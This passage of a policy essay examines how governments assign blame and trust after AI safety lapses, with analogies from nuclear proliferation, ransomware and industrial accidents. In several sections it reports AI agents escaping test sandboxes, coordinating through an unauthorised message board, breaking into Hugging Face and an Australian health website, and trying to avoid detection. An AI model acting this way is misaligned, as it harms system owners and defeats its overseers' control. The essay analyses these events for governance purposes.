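Government pressure is a better excuse. If the White House did pressure Anthropic over the British tests, some of the blame for withholding the model shifts from the company to the US government.

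### An experiment on passing the decision on

The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can escape blame by handing a decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), they put volunteers in groups of four, with 20 points to share. The first player could give everyone five points, choose an unfair split that gave the first and second players nine points each and the other two one each, or leave the choice to the second player. One of the other two players could then retaliate by giving up one point to take up to seven from the others.

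If the first player chose the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on that player. If the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, most of it fell on the second, although the first had made this possible and still collected nine points. Many first players seem to have expected this, since more than half delegated when punishment was possible, but only about a sixth did when it was not. Bartling and Fischbacher could predict punishment best from how much each player's move had raised the chance of the unfair result, and less well from the fairness of the final payoffs.

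Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman (2013) then let the second player choose only between two unfair splits. Delegation still protected the first player from punishment. Punishers took more from the powerless second player than they did when the first player had chosen directly.

A government that leaves AI safety to companies with a financial interest in racing is in a similar position to the first player. The experiments suggest that it will be punished only lightly if something goes wrong, perhaps even if it left the companies little choice. But the experiments apply only partly to states. The punishers knew who had decided, whereas Britain cannot tell whether Anthropic or the White House kept Mythos 5.1 from its testers. The punishers were also dealing with strangers in a laboratory, while a British minister who depends on American intelligence has strong reasons not to punish Washington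 at all, however much he blames it.

Players could also take away only seven points in total, so a player who punished one person heavily had less left for the other. Outside the laboratory, a critic can hold a company fully responsible for breaking its promise and its government fully responsible for letting that happen. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point when he wrote that responsibility is not a bucket that empties as people share it out.

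The first player also gave the decision away for good, whereas Washington can take back decisions about AI models, as it did in June. Observers may therefore reasonably blame Washington more for the decisions it leaves to companies, though neither experiment tested this.

### The lone offender in Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory for about 25 years. He also led a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network began to collapse in October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said his government had not authorised him. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but confined him to his house and refused to let foreign investigators question him.

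The claim that Khan acted alone was weak in law. A state is responsible for what its officials do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The standard example is a case from the 1920s in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their status and the means the state had given them. Khan had used his position at a state laboratory in much the same way. It is less clear whether Pakistan had broken a duty, since it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

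Many people also doubted that the story was true, because it is hard to ship centrifuges out of a military state without soldiers noticing. Khan later withdrew his confession, and in 2008 he said the army had supervised a shipment to North Korea.

The deflection still worked. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and in June 2004 President Bush made it a major non-NATO ally. In January 2009, Washington sanctioned individuals and private companies over the network, but not the Pakistani state.

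Pakistan did lose trust over Khan's network. Other governments were willing to overlook its part in the affair, but they did not believe it was a safe holder of nuclear technology. Washington refused to offer it a civilian nuclear deal like India's, and the network was one of the usual reasons given. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to adopt laws against private people helping others to acquire weapons of mass destruction, so governments would have a clear duty to stop anyone who did what Khan had done.

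### Ransomware and Russia

In 2021 the United States was the country assigning responsibility to another government. That May, DarkSide, a criminal group that investigators believed was based in Russia, attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days. President Biden said there was no evidence that Russia's government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the attack.

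In July another group, REvil, used a flaw in widely used business software to lock the files of hundreds of companies. Biden told Vladimir Putin that he expected Russia to act against ransomware gangs on its soil, even those the state had not sponsored, if the United States gave it enough information to identify them. The demand followed the same logic as the Corfu Channel judgment, and the offer of information was clever because Russia could not then claim ignorance.

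Russia's security service announced in January 2022 that it had detained 14 alleged members of REvil at Washington's request. The detentions were a real result, but they came when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine and may have wanted to look cooperative. The invasion the next month ended most of this cooperation.

Other governments could now use Biden's argument against the United States. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers in Lyon. France could send the US government the evidence and ask what it was going to do about the company, without having to show that anyone in Washington had ordered the break-in. A lawful AI company that made a mistake would certainly deserve less blame than a criminal ransomware gang like REvil, but the US government could still be responsible for the harm. Canada was held responsible for the fumes from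 the smelter at Trail, which was also a lawful business.

### When deflection works

A government can most easily shift blame to a company when the government's accusers want to avoid a quarrel with it. The Bush administration had little wish to lose Pakistan as an ally over Khan, just as Britain has little wish to lose access to American models. Shifting blame is also easier when the government names a culprit and visibly acts against him, as Pakistan did with a confession and Russia did with arrests. Sometimes deflection works because it is true, and Washington can fairly say it had nothing to do with Google's late report.

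A government can't deflect blame onto a company if someone can prove that the state instructed the company to act, or if a treaty makes the state answerable regardless, as one does for activities in space. Deflection is also less convincing when the government knew about a danger and had the power to stop it. American officials could plausibly say they had no way to control the release of a frontier model until June 2026, when the Commerce Department took two off the market in one evening. If the next dangerous model goes on sale without a safety report, foreign governments will know that Washington could have intervened.

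Officials have a reason to keep their role informal and unpublished, because Britain could make a far stronger complaint about a written order than about a request whose date and wording it may never see.

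## What other governments have said and done

The fifth premise is that others stop accepting a custodian after a breach. A government that did this would presumably name the broken promise and then change how it treats whoever broke it. Governments have said a lot about frontier AI since the summer of 2026, but they rarely mention broken promises. The clearest accusation came a year earlier, from members of a parliament acting on their own.

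### The British parliamentarians' letter

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind about the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign group PauseAI organised and published the letter. As Nolan reported, the signatories called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

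They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name each model's outside testers and give the test dates. Each request addressed a gap in how Google had handled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, had been responsible for Britain's nuclear weapons as defence secretary. He warned of a dangerous race if leading companies like Google treated such commitments as optional.

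Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. But it also named some of its outside testers to TIME, which it had not done in the previous five months, so the letter probably had some effect. The letter did not settle when Google owes a report, and six months later the company was arguing about whether an update to Deep Think needed new evaluations.

The letter is good evidence that politicians can accuse a company of breaking its word over a missing safety report. It is weak evidence about governments, because members of Parliament can sign open letters without committing ministers to anything. The British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit and was the natural party to complain, but ministers do not appear to have backed the accusation. The parliamentarians directed their complaint at Google, not the United States, and they left out Meta,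 although Nolan notes that Meta's safety report for its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's first one.

### Tests that reached real systems

The American models that broke into other people's computers during tests in the summer of 2026 were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Developers often test an agent's hacking skills by giving it targets inside a sealed-off network. Some of the agents escaped from the sealed network, and others were never in one because the testers had connected them to the internet by mistake.

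In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations later described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

These incidents were much easier for politicians to use than a late system card. They had victims and dates, and a minister could explain one to voters in a sentence. Whether a late system card breaks a promise depends on whether "publicly report" means on the day of launch or a month later.

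### Australia's quarrel with OpenAI

On 18 July an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the agent had been denied information and found its own way to the systems behind the site. It did not reach anyone's personal records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the site's security to a fence that was not particularly high, but said that nobody had asked the agent to climb it.

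OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public two weeks later, after telephoning Sam Altman to express "extreme concern". He said the company had taken far too long and had given notice in an unacceptable way. There is no obvious excuse for using a general email address, but whether OpenAI took too long depends on when it found out. Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, reports that the company notified officials after discovering the activity, which may have been weeks after it happened. Compton also places the incident in June, while Albanese dated it to July.

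Albanese announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. The government closed the website and moved its data to more secure systems. No other government is known to have gone this far in response to a particular AI company's lapse.

But the lapse was not a broken promise. Albanese objected to the intrusion and to the slow, careless notice, and he did not accuse OpenAI of going back on anything it had told Australia. That accusation would have been difficult to make, because OpenAI had announced its framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents only the week before he spoke.

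Albanese also took his complaint to OpenAI. Biden had told Putin in 2021 that Russia was answerable for criminals on its soil, and Albanese could have made a similar demand of Washington about a company in San Francisco, but the Associated Press reports no such demand. His public support for the industry as a whole did not weaken either. In late August, before OpenAI's email arrived, he had told business leaders that Australia wanted investment in frontier AI and large data centres, provided the public accepted them, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). His ministers did not withdraw that invitation in September.

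### The Call for Control

Albanese had by then also signed an international appeal. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made demands of three groups:

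- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

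Published counts of the countries that signed differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 plus the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute counts 22. The text on the Finnish president's site has 22 names, but one is the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and two are Finnish, so the names represent 20 countries. These include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The list remained open to others.

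None of the five nuclear-weapon states signed. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent. South Africa and Kazakhstan, which did sign, are among the few countries that have given up nuclear weapons.

The leaders accused nobody and named no company or country. They asked companies for much the same things that companies had promised in Seoul two years earlier, but did not mention the Seoul commitments, although doing so would have helped their case. In Seoul, the leading companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and consider outside evaluations, and 27 nations, including Canada, Germany and Kenya, had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

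The word "mandatory" in the first demand, for testing, may imply a judgement on the old promises, because a government satisfied with voluntary testing would have less reason to make it mandatory. This is the best evidence in the Call for the fifth premise, but it is indirect, since governments also impose mandatory tests on aircraft makers with excellent records because the consequences of one failure are so bad. The leaders' stated reasons were that models had recently escaped their tests and that development might outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks.

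### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. It had first debated AI in 2023, but the Center on International Cooperation describes the September meeting as its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France, which held the presidency that month, invited outside speakers. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the two developers were expected to brief the council. A Chinese-language report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company.

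They were the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio said that some companies' agents had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what the executives wanted. Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim in July, wanted developers to be required to share the full record of what their agents do. He was as worried about a few companies and countries holding powerful AI as about the AI itself.

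Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. OpenAI had made a similar promise in Seoul, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before he spoke. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention any minister asking him what evidence OpenAI had before the attack that it could control those agents.

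ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, as saying that the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that they were right. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards.

Miliband was refusing to accept the companies as sole custodians, as the fifth premise predicts, but he did not need a broken promise to justify this because the companies had already disclaimed the role. They have some interest in doing so, since a company that asks for rules can share the blame when something goes wrong, and rules can burden smaller rivals more. Whatever its motives, a company that tells the Security Council it needs supervision gives other governments a simpler reason to intervene than a list of late system cards does.

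Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, responded for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", and that the country wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke of keeping America's lead safely and responsibly. He was presenting the United States as a responsible leader while ruling out any international body that could check that claim.

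### China's unnamed hegemon

China came closest to accusing the United States. At the same meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques and forcing countries to take sides, and criticised major powers that sought "digital hegemony", without naming them. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He said that every country had a right to choose its own AI technology, and he encouraged governments to support open-source models.

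He returned to the theme on 24 November, when he opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) also reports that he objected to governments stretching the definition of national security and putting up technological barriers. That describes the American export controls of June fairly well. In the same speech he called China a "responsible major country", the kind of language the nuclear-weapon states use about themselves.

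Fu's charge was about domination and exclusion. He did not say that the United States had promised anyone access to its models, or that American companies had broken their word about safety. The latter accusation would have been awkward for China, whose own leading developers had mostly promised very little. China also gains when other countries choose its open models over closed American ones. That interest doesn't make the complaint false, and European governments had raised much the same worry in June.

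Others in China are more alarmed by the technology itself. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Bengio and Amodei expressed the same fear in New York. It would apply even to a developer that had kept all its promises, including a Chinese one.

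The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which suggests that Beijing still thinks it can work with Washington on this subject despite their rivalry.

### European worries about dependence

President Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models. He also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use, so that they would not "depend on a handful of private actors", Xinhua reported. France did not sign the Call for Control that week, but it convened the Security Council meeting. In November Macron launched his own appeal, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories affirmed a "common responsibility" for safe AI.

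Macron's remark is ambiguous. A country may want to audit a supplier because the supplier has misled it, or because relying on any supplier it can't check would be foolish. He seems to have meant the second. So did Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, who wanted Europe to be able to "choose for itself". She also appointed a group of experts to examine what AI means for Finnish security. According to *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*, published by the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, the group was to find ways for Finland to strengthen its position and report by the end of November. Its task did not include investigating whether companies had kept their promises.

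Europeans had good reason to think this way after that summer, when the American government, according to Fortune (2026), spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. A European minister could fully trust Anthropic's safety reports and still worry about suddenly losing access to the model.

Britain's position was the most delicate, because it wanted to lead on AI safety without quarrelling with the United States, which has most of the models. In July Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called for global rules and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister by September, said he wanted to broker a global agreement. On 22 September his office issued a press release, *Prime Minister drives global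 work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), covering both his AI diplomacy and the firing of an American torpedo from a British undersea drone. It presented the two countries as joining forces on new technology. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

Burnham's public position didn't harden after that. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans stay in control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Almost any government, including the American one, could support that principle.

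The European Union is in a stronger legal position. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. The Commission can act on a breach of the Act without showing that a company broke a voluntary promise, so the Seoul commitments are less important to Europe as grounds for complaint. The Act is less help with Europe's dependence on American models, because the Commission can't make the US government release one. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first, so there was little that European law could regulate.

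### Smaller states and the United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September. Four years earlier, it had come up in five. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned the Security Council that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later. President Zelensky of Ukraine was worried about machines that decide what happens on the battlefield. Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls and any international talks to stay strictly between governments, which would leave little room for the independent inspectors that other speakers wanted.

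Countries without frontier models want protection from dangerous AI, but they also want to use AI. The signatories of the Call for Control asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. This request resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received a right to civilian nuclear technology. A Kenyan official might reasonably fear that stricter oversight of frontier models would give the few countries that have them more control over the technology.

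António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, tried to address both concerns. On 23 November he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies must be accountable. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments "acted to hold their makers to account".

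He reverses the order of events in the fifth premise, arguing that trust comes after enforcement. In his view, the world has not yet had good reason to trust AI companies and has little trust to withdraw. He also compared AI with nuclear energy, where inspectors can check compliance, rather than with nuclear disarmament, where they can't.

### Promises, incidents or dependence

| Who spoke | Whom they blamed | Broken promise named? | What they did next |
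|---|---|---|---|
| 60 British parliamentarians, August 2025 | Google | Yes, the Seoul commitments | Asked Google for clear deadlines and named testers |
| Australia, September 2026 | OpenAI | No; an intrusion and late notice | Closed the website and opened an inquiry |
| Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, September 2026 | Nobody by name | No | Called for mandatory tests and a possible new institution |
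| Britain, September 2026 | Nobody by name | No | Planned to seek global standards through the G20 |
| France, September 2026 | Nobody by name; warned of dependence on a few private actors | No | Convened the Security Council and launched the Paris Call |
| China, September and November 2026 | Unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony" | No | Promoted open models and a larger role for the UN |
| UN Secretary-General, November 2026 | Companies in general, as not yet accountable | No | Called for a global framework within a year |

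The timing supports the same reading. In the year before March 2026, Google published its report late, xAI released a model that failed its own honesty test, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Foreign politicians responded to only one of these, with a single letter. About two months after agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 20 countries issued a joint appeal and the Security Council met.

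Several things changed at once that summer, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause. The models had become more capable, and the people who built them were expressing fear in public. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. Earlier lapses may also have made governments readier to believe the worst, an indirect effect like the one Knopf described among non-nuclear states. But if broken AI promises had had this effect, some official would probably have cited them as a strong argument when asking for binding rules.

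Even campaigners had largely shifted their attention to the incidents. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) argued that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves because systems were "escaping containment and committing crimes". He wanted licences, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous work, whereas the parliamentarians had asked a year earlier for a timetable of safety reports.

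No government appears to have accused the United States by name of breaking a promise about AI safety. The open complaints about Washington concern access, such as Narayan's argument for British "sovereign AI capability" after the June ban. A critic could cite one promise, the agreement on thresholds that the United States joined as one of 27 nations in Seoul. Kratsios's rejection of new global structures fits poorly with that agreement, but American officials could say that they are still working on thresholds in their own way.

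### Measured against the nuclear case

The four features that sustain the charge against the nuclear-weapon states are mostly missing in the case of AI. The British parliamentarians, however, had a named promisor, Google, and an agreed text, which is probably why their letter reads so much like a complaint at a review conference and why it got a direct answer. In 2026 most leaders addressed companies as a group or spoke about the technology, so nobody in particular had to reply.

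The nuclear and AI cases differ most in what South Africa and Kazakhstan gave up. South Africa dismantled its own nuclear weapons and Kazakhstan gave up those it inherited from the Soviet Union, so both can tell the nuclear-weapon states that they have kept their side of the bargain. Neither gave up anything comparable in AI when the companies made their promises, so in September 2026 their leaders could ask for safer models but could not claim that anyone owed them this in return.

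A regular forum is starting to appear. Guterres pointed to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and to the scientific panel, which is meant to give them all the same evidence. A delegate to the Dialogue could ask what had become of each of the Seoul commitments, though the American delegate could truthfully answer that the United States government never signed them.

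## Whether lost credibility lasts, and how it is regained

Credibility is a belief held by other people, who can hold it more or less strongly and can change their minds. A company may deserve to lose a government's trust and still keep it, or lose that trust and later win it back. Saying that a custodian has forfeited its credibility wrongly implies that trust is like a wrecked flat's deposit, which the tenant can't earn back by being tidy somewhere else. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how much a state's past conduct affects what others expect of it.

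### Do past actions matter?

During the Cold War, many American strategists believed that backing down in one place would invite challenges everywhere else. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer disputed this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), arguing that adversaries usually attribute a state's retreat to its circumstances, not its character, so they don't expect it to back down next time. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and the Cold War and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do. They looked at the opponent's power and what it had at stake.

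Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that Press was wrong to contrast a state's past actions with its interests, because leaders partly infer those interests from past actions. They also thought that the critics had studied decisions made too late, during crises, when leaders concentrate on new information. For example, before invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina's rulers expected Britain not to fight for them, partly because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. A historian who studied only the crisis would miss that earlier judgment.

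Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their view on records of military disputes between 1816 and 2001. A state that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. They controlled for relative power, distance, alliances and how often the state got into disputes. When they left out challenges from the country the state had yielded to, the increase fell from over 100% to about 60%. States that yielded over territory were more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, but yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on such challenges. A change of leader did not seem to restore a state's reputation.

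A critic answered them in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, arguing that the United States doesn't have to intervene in one country to coerce another. The results on territory partly support this, since they suggest that observers draw fairly narrow lessons. If governments judge AI companies similarly, a late report from Google would lead them to expect more late reports, but not necessarily to doubt that Google protects its models from theft.

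Nearly all this evidence concerns resolve, the willingness to risk war, but a resolute state can still be careless with dangerous technology. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open how far their findings apply to honesty and reliability. They mention other studies in their War on the Rocks article, *What American Credibility Myth?*, that found evidence of reputations for honesty and that reputation affects government borrowing and economic sanctions.

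Research on alliances comes closer to promise-keeping. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that breaking an alliance is a useful sign of future unreliability only if it separates reliable partners from unreliable ones. If almost any state would have done the same, observers learn little from the violation about the state that did. The same reasoning would help an AI company whose competitors also publish late, but it would give outsiders a reason to distrust all of them.

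None of this establishes how long a bad reputation lasts. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed in their main analysis that its effect shrinks by a tenth each year and disappears after a decade. Research on lending provides better evidence about how a reputation recovers. The political scientist Michael Tomz found that governments with a record of default could improve their standing with investors by repaying in hard times. Repaying in a boom impressed investors less, because even an unreliable borrower might do that.

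### One company's accident, everyone's problem

Outsiders who can't tell companies apart may blame the whole industry for one company's failure. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, called the accident "an industry issue". He had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but competitors agreed that another company's accident could hurt them.

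In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied 92 smaller accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000, following the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of 1989, and was negligible after 1989.

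The improvement coincided with Responsible Care, a programme run by the industry's trade association. Member companies opened their plants to visitors, told local people about the risks and helped one another in emergencies. Barnett and King found that an accident did less damage to other companies when the company that had it belonged to the programme. They suggest that when investors and neighbours already knew about a plant, they learned less that was new and alarming from an accident there. The passage of time since Bhopal did not explain the results.

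But members of Responsible Care did not cut pollution faster than other companies. King and Michael Lenox, who studied the programme in 2000, concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had also found weaknesses in it. An industry can apparently win back some confidence by communicating better, without changing much of what it does. However, pollution differs from accident risk, and share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, which depends partly on whether they expect new regulation. A government deciding whether to rely on a company's safety tests has different concerns.

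American nuclear operators went further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant. Its founding chairman called each licence-holder "a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* after this idea. The institute rates the plants and lets chief executives see how their competitors have done, but does not publish the ratings.

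In 1987 the government's regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted, but after the closure it complained to the owner's board, and senior executives left. Rees thought that peer pressure worked partly because the regulator backed it. Even so, Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that regulators had approved no new nuclear plant in the United States since the accident. High costs also discouraged construction, but better inspection did not quickly restore the industry's position.

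AI companies now also bear the consequences of one another's failures. After the summer's escapes and break-ins, world leaders demanded stronger controls on all frontier models, including those of companies that had reported no incident. Peer inspection would be harder to arrange for AI companies, though. Most American electricity companies had regional monopolies in 1979, so they had little reason to fear losing customers to another operator that inspected them. If Anthropic's engineers inspected OpenAI, they would see work that Anthropic would very much like to copy.

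Barnett and King measured losses to other companies but not to the United States, although the company responsible for Bhopal was American. Their study therefore doesn't establish whether distrust also spreads from companies to their government. So far, foreign governments have mostly blamed AI companies for safety lapses and the US government for restricting access.

### A shelved model and a delayed one

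In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). In other words, the model was too likely to do things the user had not allowed.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not think it settled much. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached this one. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield said he saw less change the more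 AI companies talked about slowing down.

The decision is still better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But it came two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and while California was investigating the company, so another scandal would have been damaging. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests the decision delayed its business only briefly.

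On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

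Six weeks is a short delay for anyone worried about the technology, but it could do more for Anthropic's credibility than for the world's safety. A company that makes a real sacrifice is more likely to be sincere, as is a researcher who gives up shares to speak out.

Outsiders can't measure that cost. They have only Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have started in November, and a company might delay it for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of chips. The timing also reduced the risk to Anthropic. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Announcing the delay before the sale would have put more money at stake.

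Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, then slowed down that November although no promise required it to. This is encouraging evidence about its intentions at the time. Other governments can't count on another slowdown when they plan, because Anthropic has not said it will do the same next time.

### Companies that write their own terms

Some observers doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly trying to earn trust. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, via PBS News, 2026) reports the view of experts, analysts and former government evaluators that the companies seemed to want to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules.

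The next day, 29 September, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. The steps are voluntary, though the accord says it may make sense to put them into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

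The accord fits the sceptical reading well. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but controls can pass that test and still be too weak. However, the president's signature ties the American government to these promises more closely than the Biden administration's announcement did in 2023. If the companies ignore the accord, American officials will find it harder to deny any connection to the promises.

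The sceptics may be right about motives, but the restraint could still be worth something, because a company can want good publicity and also fear its own models. It would be more convincing if it accepted terms that somebody else had written. Amodei moved in that direction in his November essay, though supporting a law is much easier than obeying one. Ortutay reports that he asked for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for rules that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

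### The Paris Call as a test

On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The call remained open to new signatories, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did Google, Meta or China.

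The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, much as they had in Seoul. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in the same sentence they added "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outsiders little access could cite those practices as a reason to give no more.

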